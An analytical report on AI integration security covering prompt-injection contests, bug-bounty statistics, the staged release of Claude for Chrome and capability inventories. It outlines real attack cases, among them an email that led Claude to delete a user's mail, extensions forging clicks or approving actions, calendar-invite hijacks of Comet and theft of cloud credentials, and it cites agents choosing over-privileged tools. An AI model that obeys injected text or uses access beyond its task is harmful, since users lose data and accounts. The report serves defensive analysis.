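To exploit a capability that nobody has noticed, an attacker must first discover it, and the competitions left out this step. If the chance of discovering it is f, the overall chance of harm is f × q × s, where q is again the chance that injected text reaches the model and s is the chance that the text works. The organisers chose the harmful action and provided a place for the text, which set f and q to 1, so the competitions measured only s. A high s means that an attacker who knows about a capability can probably trigger it, but it doesn't indicate how long the capability would otherwise have gone undiscovered.

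In the real cases, the hard part was often finding the capability or the route to it, as with Google's keys, which took no trick to use. None of those discoveries could have happened in the first competition, because its simulated tools could do only what the organisers had written them to do.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the second competition, calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. These contests work well for comparing how easily models follow instructions in injected text. To look for unknown capabilities, the organisers would have to give contestants a real integration, with its permissions and connections, and let them choose their own targets.

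## What bug-bounty data show and leave out

Bug bounties let outsiders attack real products and, within limits, choose their own targets, which contestants in the two competitions could not do. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, publishes yearly figures on the AI flaws researchers report through it. These reports have grown rapidly, probably in part because more people are looking. Bounty rules also tend to exclude excess capability unless a researcher can show how an attacker would use it.

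### How a bounty programme works

Suppose a researcher discovers that an airline's chat assistant will show one passenger another passenger's booking. The airline's bounty policy defines a scope, meaning the products that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw the airline will consider. Many companies also promise in their policies not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The researcher sends a report explaining how to reproduce the leak, and a triage team checks it. At HackerOne, the team confirms that the flaw is real and in scope, assesses its severity and passes it to the people who can fix it, according to company co-founder Rice (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. A report that passes these checks counts as valid. If somebody else reported the same leak first, the later report is a duplicate and usually earns nothing.

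Payment depends mainly on severity, and sometimes on the quality of the report. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays $30,000 for a critical code-injection flaw with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a low-quality one. It pays nothing for a low-severity flaw. Some companies instead run a disclosure programme, which accepts reports but pays no rewards.

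A company that pays for a bug report does not have to publish it, so other companies with similar integrations may not learn about the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies kept quiet about the flaws after paying.

### More reports, and more people looking

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. Valid reports about AI rose 210% from the year before, and valid reports of prompt injection rose 540%. Reports of excessive agency, the OWASP category closest to excess capability, more than tripled. The number of programmes involving AI rose 270% to 1,121. Knowles (2025), in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks*, reports that researchers earned more than $2.1 million for AI flaws, under 3% of the $81 million HackerOne's bounty programmes paid for all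 flaws.

The number of valid AI reports rose by 210%, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of programmes rose by 270%, to 3.7 times. Valid AI reports per programme therefore fell by about 16% (3.1 / 3.7 is 0.84), so the rise in total reports does not by itself show that AI products became three times as dangerous.

The 16% is a rough estimate. HackerOne's press release describes the 1,121 as programmes with AI in scope, but the full report also counts programmes that merely received a valid AI report, so an increase in reports can itself raise the number of programmes. Knowles describes the same 1,121 as new AI assets, up 73%, which would imply that reports per asset rose by about 79%. HackerOne's own figure is the better one to use, though its two editions may cover periods of different lengths. HackerOne says it compiled the previous edition between June 2023 and August 2024.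 If the earlier count of reports covered 15 months and the later one 12, reports per programme could have risen by about 5%.

Even a reliable figure would not measure how many flaws exist. Suppose a product has F flaws, and each of n researchers independently has a probability p of finding any particular one. The expected number they find between them is

F × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

If a product has 100 flaws and each researcher has a 1% chance of finding each one, ten researchers would find about 10 flaws and twenty would find about 18, even though the product is the same. In HackerOne's surveys, the share of researchers who test AI systems rose from 9% to 19% in a year. Total rewards for AI flaws also rose faster than the number of valid reports, so the average payment per report went up by about 40%, which gave researchers another reason to look.

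HackerOne has more direct evidence that rewards affect what researchers find. It examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its rewards by at least 20%, and compared the 12 weeks before the cut with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell by 22% on average, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. The number of critical flaws itself is unlikely to have halved within three months. But HackerOne doesn't describe a comparison group, and some companies may have cut rewards after an unusually busy period, when reports would have fallen anyway. HackerOne also sells bounty programmes, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

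There were probably also more flaws to find. In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the bounty hunter Justin Gardner describes a steep rise in companies' use of AI in their business functions, and thinks many of the new flaws come from that use. The published totals don't separate the effect of these additional flaws from that of the increase in effort.

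### Did the growth stop in 2026?

HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) puts two-year growth in valid AI reports at 222%. If both HackerOne publications use 2024 as the baseline and count in the same way, there were 3.1 times as many valid AI reports after one year and 3.22 times as many after two. Growth in the second year would then be only about 4%, less than the 9% rise in valid reports of all kinds.

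That would be a surprising slowdown, since companies were connecting AI to more of their systems. Researchers may have turned to other work, since reports of flaws in source code tripled in the same year. It is at least as likely that HackerOne changed how it counts reports. Its 2026 report uses newer category names, including "system prompt leakage", which rose 557% over two years. To calculate that rise, HackerOne must have had a 2024 figure for a category that its 2025 report did not list, so it probably reclassified older reports. If this added 20% to the 2024 baseline and left the 2025 total unchanged, growth in the second year would be about 25%. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

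### The flood of AI-written reports

Researchers also use AI to find flaws and write reports, which has greatly increased the work of checking them. Rice reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions of all kinds in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, the same share as before. The number of valid reports therefore also grew by about 76%, which contradicts the conclusion in *AI bug bounty in 2026* that the increase was "almost entirely noise". Of the roughly 20,000 additional submissions, about 5,000 were valid, but reviewers still had to check the other 15,000.

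In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague argues instead that the increase reflects real vulnerabilities. This is right for March, but HackerOne's total of valid reports for the year to June 2026 was only about 9% higher than the year before. Either March was exceptional or HackerOne used two definitions of "valid".

Small teams suffered most from bad reports. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* says fake reports overwhelmed projects including curl, a widely used data-transfer program, and the file-sharing software Nextcloud, and that some organisations suspended their bounty programmes. Curl left HackerOne and returned a month later without offering money. By April 2026, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said the problem had gone. Rice attributes the improvement to skilled researchers using better tools, while *AI bug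 bounty in 2026* attributes it to the end of payments. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from curl's experience which mattered more.

Other companies kept paying but asked for more proof. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google changed its Android and Chrome programmes to favour quality and real-world impact, because many AI-assisted reports described flaws that nobody could exploit. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks researchers for a working proof of concept and announces changes to how it rewards low-risk findings. These are sensible ways to reduce the load on triage teams. But someone who notices that an assistant has unnecessary access to payroll may have no attack to demonstrate yet, and stricter rules make that report less likely to earn a reward.

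A capability can also remain dangerous long after someone has found it, because fixes have not kept up with valid reports. Rice reports that companies fixed only about 19% more flaws than a year earlier, and HackerOne's backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026.

HackerOne sells help with these problems. It promoted a new product for checking reports by citing the March figures in the product's announcement, and its 2026 report links most of its main findings to something the company sells. The counts of reports and payments are probably sound, but HackerOne's own triage helps determine which reports are valid. Its claim that customers avoided $3 billion in losses in 2025 is more doubtful because the estimate combines valid reports with average breach costs and assumed breach rates. It can therefore rise with the number of reports even if no attacker would have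 found the flaws.

### What AI companies pay for

A bounty programme's rules determine whether a report counts as valid. In a Microsoft podcast (2024), company researcher Andrew Paverd explains that a programme first needs a clear definition of a bug. For AI products, companies disagree about that definition. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 put it in scope, compared with 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data put it in scope.

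Their data end in August 2025, and two large companies have changed their rules since. Google launched a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025, which SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes. OpenAI (2026) started a programme for safety problems in March, alongside its existing one for security. Anthropic has a bounty for its infrastructure and code, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has detailed rules for its Copilot coding assistant. The main differences are:

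| Programme | Examples of what it pays for | Examples of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak private information | Jailbreaks, and prompt injection as a content problem |
| Microsoft's consumer Copilot | Code injection, faulty access control and leaks of information | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, and flaws caused by a user's configuration |
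| OpenAI's safety programme | Outside text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, and other agent actions with plausible and material harm | Jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
| GitHub Copilot | An agent that reaches outside its assigned repository (a project's store of code) or skips a required approval | Steering an agent within its assigned repository |

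Google appears to pay for the harm a prompt injection causes and to treat an injection that merely changes the model's answer as a content problem. This would explain why SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives examples of injections that qualify, such as one that makes Google Home unlock a door. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google wants content problems reported through each product's feedback button because it records details that its safety teams need.

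OpenAI's bug-bounty rules explicitly cover hijacked agents, but an attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. That threshold makes reports easier to check and also excludes less reliable attacks that could still do serious damage if sent to many people.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product affected by EchoLeak, had its own bounty for just one month in 2026. According to Microsoft, it ran from 17 February to 18 March and was open only to participants in a hacking event. The programme had ended by the time Cato reported the ReLeak attacks that summer, although Microsoft may still pay for such findings under its standard policy. Both Copilot programmes also exclude kinds of flaw for which Microsoft is already working on a broad fix. This exclusion keeps Microsoft from paying repeatedly for one known weakness, but it gives researchers less reason to look for new ways to exploit that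 weakness. Microsoft has had to block such routes in Copilot one by one.

### Why excess capability goes unreported

Under most of these rules, a report earns a bounty when it shows someone crossing an access boundary. If G is again the set of actions an integration's access allows, a report usually qualifies if it shows the integration acting outside G, or an outsider using actions in G against the integration's owner. Excess capability lies inside G, so it doesn't cross a boundary by itself.

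GitHub's bug-bounty rules are the clearest example. Its server for connecting AI tools uses the customer's own credentials, and GitHub notes that it "can reach whatever you can reach". A researcher who shows that a model used this access in a way the customer didn't want has found a prompt injection, which does not earn a reward by itself. The researcher must also show the server going beyond what the credentials allow. If a customer supplies credentials for 50 projects when the task needs one, access to the other 49 does not count as a flaw under these rules.

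In the imaginary firm, a researcher who noticed the assistant's access to payroll would have trouble finding anyone to pay for the report. The supplier could reply that the firm's administrator chose the service account. Microsoft's bounties exclude flaws caused by a user's configuration, and its Microsoft 365 programme also excludes customers' own badly designed agents. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, likewise makes users responsible for reviewing the commands the agent proposes. The firm could restrict the access itself, but with only 200 people it is unlikely to run a bounty.

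Suppliers have good reasons for these exclusions. They often cannot know which permissions a customer needs, and paying for every report of a broad permission would bring in thousands more reports. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which used to cover AI products too, also note that risks of abuse are often inherent in useful features.

The argument is weaker when the supplier chose the default. Google at first classed its API keys' behaviour as intended, and ServiceNow responded to agents recruiting one another by updating its documentation. The rules of Microsoft's 365 bounty programme exclude any flaw that a change to the documentation can resolve, so a similar finding there would probably not have earned a bounty.

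Exclusions don't stop all research. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. Truffle Security, AppOmni, Aim and Varonis had another reason to investigate, because they sell security products and benefit from publicity. This incentive is strongest for products with many customers. An unusual combination of permissions at one company would attract little attention, even if it were just as dangerous to that company.

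Access problems seem to be common in AI incidents. HackerOne cites IBM research in which 13% of organisations reported a security incident involving AI, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Without a matching figure for organisations that had no incident, this does not show that poor controls caused the incidents. But it suggests that bounty programmes pay least for a kind of weakness that many affected organisations had.

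### What the data leave out

HackerOne measures how quickly companies respond to reports and fix flaws. According to its 2026 report, the average time to resolve a valid report fell from 135 days to 62 over two years. The count starts when somebody reports the flaw, so it leaves out the time the flaw went undiscovered. To measure that time, HackerOne would also need the date each capability appeared. For a flaw like the one in Google's keys, it would need a separate date for every customer.

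Even with those dates, the average time to discovery would be too low, because the flaws that stay hidden longest would be missing. Suppose that some flaws take a month to find and others five years. A study of products released a year ago could include only the flaws that researchers had found within that year.

HackerOne's totals leave out many reports. Microsoft and Google receive reports through their own systems, so the totals would not have included EchoLeak or the API key flaw. Piao and colleagues found ten AI companies with private programmes, whose rules only invited researchers can see. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's bounty for model safety as invite-only, and OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms. HackerOne counts its own customers' private programmes, but it publishes only combined figures, which don't show which integrations had flaws or what access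 those integrations had.

The largest gap is in tools that companies build for their own staff, such as Binance's, which outsiders can test only by invitation. To invite them, a company has to either trust strangers with internal access or build a realistic copy. Products meant for the public have a similar gap before release. GitHub excludes Copilot features that are not yet publicly available, so bounty hunters can't earn rewards for a new feature until attackers can reach it too.

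## Staged exposure: the release of Claude for Chrome

A company that wants to find flaws before a product's general release has to arrange the testing itself, and one way is staged exposure. Anthropic released Claude for Chrome in steps between August 2025 and August 2026. The product, which Anthropic later renamed Claude in Chrome, is an extension for Google's Chrome browser that lets the Claude model read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. Anthropic published attack success rates at three points during the release, but outside researchers still found a serious flaw after the extension had opened to every paying customer.

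### Four ways to limit exposure

The imaginary firm could also have introduced its office assistant in stages. It could have started with ten volunteers, let the assistant search only the project folders, or required an employee to confirm each outgoing message. It could also have limited the assistant to reading and summarising mail at first, and allowed it to send messages a few months later.

Starting with few users limits the number of victims, but each user is as exposed as in a full release. Restricting the data Claude can reach or the actions it can take helps even if nobody notices an attack. Confirmation prompts leave Claude's access unchanged and rely on a person to judge each request. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) points out that people tend to ignore such prompts when they see too many.

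Claude for Chrome needed limits because it uses the logins already in the browser. Users therefore grant it access to nearly every website where they are signed in, which for an office worker could include mail, shared files and the company's internal tools. Anthropic used all four kinds of limit in the pilot. It admitted 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, had Claude ask before risky actions such as buying something or sharing personal data, and added other powers only later.

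### From 1,000 users to general release

Anthropic's *Release notes* give the dates of the early steps, and the company announced the last one in August 2026:

| Date | Who could use it | Examples of added powers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue while the user works in another tab |
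| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Working across several tabs |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and whole plans that the user approves once |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, including companies | Control from Claude's desktop app, and a link to the coding agent Claude Code |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | Automatic approval of actions that pass a safety check |

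Each step after the first added capabilities, and most also added users, which makes the evidence from one stage harder to apply to the next. If September's users had no trouble with an agent they were watching, that was only weak evidence about an agent that ran scheduled tasks in November. Companies also joined late, although a hijacked agent could do some of the worst damage in their internal systems.

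Anthropic has relaxed some limits since the pilot. The pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude now asks permission before opening them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The same guide advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Company administrators can enforce such a limit with a list of approved sites, but nothing enforces it for other users. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, automatic approval is the default in the newer version of the side panel where users talk to Claude, so software now makes many of the decisions that pilot users made themselves. Some actions, such as purchases and permanent deletions, remain off limits in every mode.

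### What the attack tests showed

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude against 123 attacks in 29 scenarios, using a mode that did not ask for confirmation. Without extra safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail. With safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports that the success rate for a separate set of browser-specific attacks fell from 35.7% to zero. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", but noted that Anthropic did not recommend the tested mode and that the default required much more user involvement.

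Anthropic ran a pilot anyway, reasonably arguing that internal tests could not reproduce the way people really browse. It hoped to learn from users' requests and new kinds of attack, and to bring attack success rates much closer to zero before a wider release.

By November, when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it had a different test. An automated attacker combined techniques that were known to work and had 100 tries in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards. The safeguards from the start of the pilot had halved the success rate in August, but in this test they lowered it only to 7.6%. They helped an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, a little more, cutting the rate from 13.8% to 10.7%. Improved safeguards brought the rates down to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Sonnet 4.

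The November safeguards later lost most of their apparent benefit too. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company explains that it retired a test first developed for the pilot because no attack in it succeeded against its newer models any more, even without safeguards. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 through it as well:

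| Test | Opus 4.5 alone | Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, August 2026 | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The two rows are not directly comparable, partly because Anthropic had changed the model's reasoning settings and the way it graded the results. But each row compares the same model with and without safeguards. The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, and only about a twentieth in the second. This is probably because the filters had learned to recognise known techniques and the red-teamers used others. Anthropic had written in November that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks.

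This matters for staged exposure because a company needs some check before each new stage. If it reuses the same test, its product may eventually pass without being much safer against new attacks. Anthropic avoided this mistake by replacing its test. With the latest safeguards, no attack in the new test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated as low-severity. Given what happened to the two earlier sets of safeguards, these rates may also prove too low once people write new attacks.

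Every rate here comes from people or programs that set out to attack Claude. Anthropic also collects attacks through "real-world monitoring" and uses them to train its models and filters, but it does not say in its announcements how many it found this way. The models and safeguards clearly improved during the year, but it is hard to tell how much the pilot's ordinary users contributed.

### A forged click

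On 21 May 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported a flaw in the extension rather than the model. Users could click a button on the claude.ai website to start one of nine ready-made tasks in the extension. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension did not check whether a person had clicked the button. Another extension with permission to run on claude.ai could therefore forge the click and start a task. The result was the same with every Claude model Manifold tried.

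The attack required the user to have a malicious or compromised extension installed, and the attacker could only choose among the nine tasks. By default, Claude also showed an approval box before it read anything. Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on, which let the task run immediately. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security* that any extension a user installs "can quietly hijack" Claude, which fits "Act without asking" mode better than the default.

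The flaw was left over from an incomplete repair. In April, the security company LayerX had found that the extension trusted any script running on claude.ai, including one put there by another extension. Such a script could give Claude any instructions. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed and described it as a confused deputy problem. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic replied a day later that it was already working on the issue, and on 6 May released a fix that LayerX considered partial. Anthropic's changes that month restricted outside scripts to the nine tasks but, as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains, did not restrict which extensions could request them.

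Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report within a day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". By 9 June, Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved. But on 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged, eight releases after the version it had first tested, and The Hacker News confirmed this by examining the software. On 14 July, 54 days after Manifold's report, there was still no patch. Anthropic has since released newer versions, but it is unclear whether they fix the flaw, which Anthropic did not mention when it announced general release in August.

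Manifold had also reported that the extension could start with its permission checks switched off. Anthropic closed this report because only the extension could use that setting, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. As far as anyone has shown, no attacker could reach the setting directly, but if a later bug exposed it, the forged click would no longer need the user's approval. As with Google's map keys, a change elsewhere could make a currently harmless capability dangerous.

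### Why the earlier stages missed it

Pilot users could not have encountered this exact flaw, because Anthropic introduced the restriction to nine tasks only in May 2026. Manifold reported the flaw within weeks. The broader weakness, that the extension trusted the wrong senders, was older. On 26 December 2025, four months after the pilot began and eight days after Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans, another security company, Koi, reported a flaw called ShadowPrompt. It let a malicious website give Claude instructions as though the user had typed them. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that Anthropic fixed it by 15 January by tightening the extension's rule for which web addresses to trust. Koi, LayerX and Manifold had reported three related problems in five months.

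Anthropic's published tests measured whether Claude followed hostile instructions in the web pages and emails it read. They were not designed to find this weakness, even if it was there from the start. A forged click involves no hostile text, since Anthropic wrote the task's instructions. The newer safety check would probably not help much either, because it compares each action with what the user asked for, and the extension treats the forged click as the user's request. To find the flaw, a tester would have had to attack the extension's code instead of the model.

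Ordinary pilot users were also unlikely to notice anything, because they clicked the real button and the right task started.

Anthropic told LayerX that it was already working on the problem, which suggests that it knew about the weakness. From late April at the latest, the difficulty was repairing it.

Flaws in Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, were closer to what Anthropic's tests covered. The security company Zenity (2026) disclosed them on 3 March. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes an attack that begins when the user asks Comet to handle a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. The agent could then steal files from the computer, or take over the user's 1Password account if the password manager's extension was installed and unlocked. As with EchoLeak, an ordinary request set off the attack,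 but only after an attacker had sent the hidden text.

The first fix was incomplete in this case too. Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* dates Zenity's report to 22 October 2025. Perplexity released its first fix on 23 January, researchers got around it, and a second fix followed in February. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* confirms that a patch was in place before publication.

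### What a pilot can be expected to find

Suppose 1,000 pilot users have 20 sessions each, and normal use triggers a certain flaw once in 100,000 sessions. The chance that it appears at least once in the pilot is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 18%.

The pilot would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of encountering the flaw at least once. The Chrome Web Store's *Claude* page listed 12 million users in late July 2026. If each had one session, the flaw would appear about 120 times.

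Now suppose the company instead invites 50 testers who each make 200 targeted tries, and each try has a 0.5% chance of success. The group would make 10,000 tries, half the number of sessions in the pilot, but it could expect 50 successes and its chance of missing the flaw would be practically zero. Just three of these testers would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

This comparison makes the testers look slightly more effective than they are, because it assumes that they are attacking the right thing. If all 50 hid instructions in web pages, they could not have found the forged click, however long they tried, but one tester who read the extension's code might have found it in an afternoon. The early group should therefore include attackers with different skills, and the company should let them attack the software around the model as well as the model itself.

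### What staging can and cannot do

Without attackers in the early group, staged exposure mainly limits damage, which is still very valuable. An attack that reached 1% of users would have affected ten of the 1,000 volunteers in the first pilot, but 120,000 of the 12 million users in July 2026. A company can also withdraw a product much more easily from 1,000 volunteers than from millions of customers who depend on it.

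Staging also gives a company time to fix flaws. In the three months between the pilot and the November expansion, Anthropic built safeguards that did much better in the test it used at the time. But staging only helps in this way if the company waits for a fix before starting the next stage. When Anthropic announced the general release, it wrote that its defences against prompt injection had given it the confidence to go ahead. If those defences were the main thing it checked, the check did not cover flaws like the forged click.

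A pilot may also be less informative than its size suggests. People who pay at least $100 a month and join a waitlist for an experimental product are probably more interested in AI, and perhaps more alert to its mistakes, than the average later user. They may also use different websites. Companies joined only in December, so Anthropic could learn little from the first four stages about how the extension would behave under a company's own rules and on its internal systems.

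A small pilot is also a poor target for criminals. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to prepare and brings in an average of $1 per user. With 1,000 users, the attacker would lose $19,000, but with 12 million, the attacker would make almost $12 million. A product that nobody attacks during its pilot may therefore be attacked once it becomes popular. Security researchers also have more reason to examine a popular product. ShadowPrompt fits this explanation because Koi reported it soon after the December expansion, but Koi may have started work earlier, and one case can't establish a pattern.

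The product also keeps changing. Anthropic published eight releases of the extension between Manifold's report in May and its check in July, and running a new pilot for each would hardly be practical. Other products can create new routes to the same agent or repeat the same mistake. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes research from September in which one extension could hijack AI features in five products, including Claude.

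Another case involved Dispatch, a feature that Anthropic introduced in March 2026 to let people send tasks from their phones to Claude's desktop app. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports a test by Forever Security in which an extension running on claude.ai used Dispatch to make Claude run code on the user's computer. Claude asked for approval, but its requests appeared on a web page that the extension controlled, and the extension clicked "Allow" itself.

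Forever Security reported this to Anthropic on 14 May, a week before Manifold's report. Anthropic accepted the finding as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. According to the researchers, Anthropic told them in October that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of that month. In early November, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing subscribers could still use it, and the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited.

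## Capability inventories: what they record and what they miss

A capability inventory records what each integration can do, so a reviewer can look for excess capability before a user or an attacker finds it. Researchers who compared the access software had with the access it needed found an excess in most of the cases they examined. However, there appears to be no study showing that inventories reduce incidents or shorten the time excess capability goes undiscovered.

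### What a useful inventory contains

An entry for the imaginary firm's office assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools | Mail connector, file search |
| Data it can read | Employees' mail and every shared folder, including payroll |
| Actions | Sending and deleting mail |
| Ways to send data out | Email to any address |
| Identity it uses | A service account for files, and each employee's login for mail |
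| Who can instruct it | Employees, and indirectly anyone who emails them |
| Owner | The IT manager |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |

This entry shows that the assistant can open payroll files and delete mail, although its task needs neither. The field listing who can instruct the assistant is the easiest to get wrong, because it should cover everyone whose text the model reads and every interface that accepts requests. A complete entry for ServiceNow's agents would have included the old chat interface.

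A product list contains much less than a capability inventory. It would record that the firm has an office assistant, who supplied it and who is responsible for it. Companies need this too, since nobody can review an integration they don't know about. Almost all the practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card for each agent, with evidence that it can reach only the data and tools it needs.

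Knowing which product a company uses is not enough to know what that product can do. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a company connecting a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to a model, chooses the server but not the individual tools the model can reach. GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, including some that delete files, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025).

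In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) compared the two kinds of list for 13 open-source agents by checking whether each list held enough information for a reviewer to notice 14 categories of risk. A standard list of software components held enough for 10.5% of the applicable categories, a list of AI components for 20.9%, and their own record of powers for 100%. They designed that record around such risks, so its perfect score means little. The low scores are more informative. A list of components can show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether it can send an email without approval.

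### Comparing granted access with used access

Once the inventory exists, a reviewer can use it to look for excess capability in four steps:

1. Record the integration's granted access, G.
2. Log the access it uses, U, over a set period.
3. Review the difference, G minus U.
4. Trace what G reaches through other systems.

This comparison rests on the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. *SkillScope* (2026) takes the principle from Saltzer and Schroeder. Ideally, the reviewer would compare G with T, the privileges the task needs. Since T is hard to determine, the reviewer measures U instead, but U can overstate or understate T.

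Some necessary access is rarely used. If the firm's assistant needs a certain folder only for an audit on one day a year, a 90-day log has about a 75% chance of missing that day, and the reviewer would then see a necessary permission listed as unused. A full year of logs would avoid this mistake, but unneeded permissions would stay in place for longer.

Other access is used but unnecessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases. The log would count each of these choices as use, along with any actions by an attacker, so the reviewer also has to check whether the access in U was for the intended task.

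It helps to know whether the integration ever needed the access in G minus U. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access that was never necessary from access that remained after its last legitimate use. The administrator can prevent the first kind by granting less at the start, but the second kind needs an expiry date.

### Tracing access through other systems

The fourth step is necessary because a tool can lead to a credential that opens other systems. Yu and colleagues distinguish granted access from reachable access, and note that an audit of a real system would have to test both. A reviewer can start with one tool, list everything its credentials open, look there for more credentials, and repeat until nothing new appears. If Binance's tool could run commands on engineers' computers, an inventory entry that listed only those computers would have omitted the deployment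 token stored on one of them.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, includes an isolated environment where an agent can run code. Customers can attach a role to this environment, meaning a set of permissions in their Amazon cloud account. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found in 2026 that malicious input could run commands in the environment and obtain the role's temporary credentials. Amazon's first fix was incomplete, and a second followed in July. An inventory entry of "runs code in isolation" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the attached role, on which the possible damage depended.

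*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers on Google's platform needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. An accurate inventory entry for such an agent would have to include the capabilities of all the others, much as with ServiceNow's teams of agents.

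### An example with 12 tools

Reviewers also have to consider what tools can do together. Suppose the office assistant now has 12 tools. These form 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2) and 220 triples (12 × 11 × 10 / 6), which is too many to discuss one by one. Instead, the reviewers label each tool according to the three parts of Willison's combination. Six tools get at least one label:

| Tool | Reads private data | Reads untrusted content | Sends data out |
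|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read calendar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search shared files | Yes | No | No |
| Look up staff records | Yes | No | No |
| Open web pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |

The calendar counts as untrusted because outsiders can send invitations. Opening a web page can send data out because the page's address can contain that data. The other six tools set reminders, book rooms, convert documents, check the time, do arithmetic and delete mail.

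No tool has all three labels, but six pairs of tools cover them. Two pairs combine the mail sender with either the mail reader or the calendar, and the other four combine the web tool with one of the four tools that read private data. Every larger set that covers all three labels contains at least one of these pairs, so the reviewers can start with six combinations instead of 286.

A reviewer can also use the labels to decide what to change. Removing the web tool eliminates four of the six pairs. Limiting the mail sender to company addresses blocks the direct route out in the other two, while still letting the assistant remind colleagues of deadlines.

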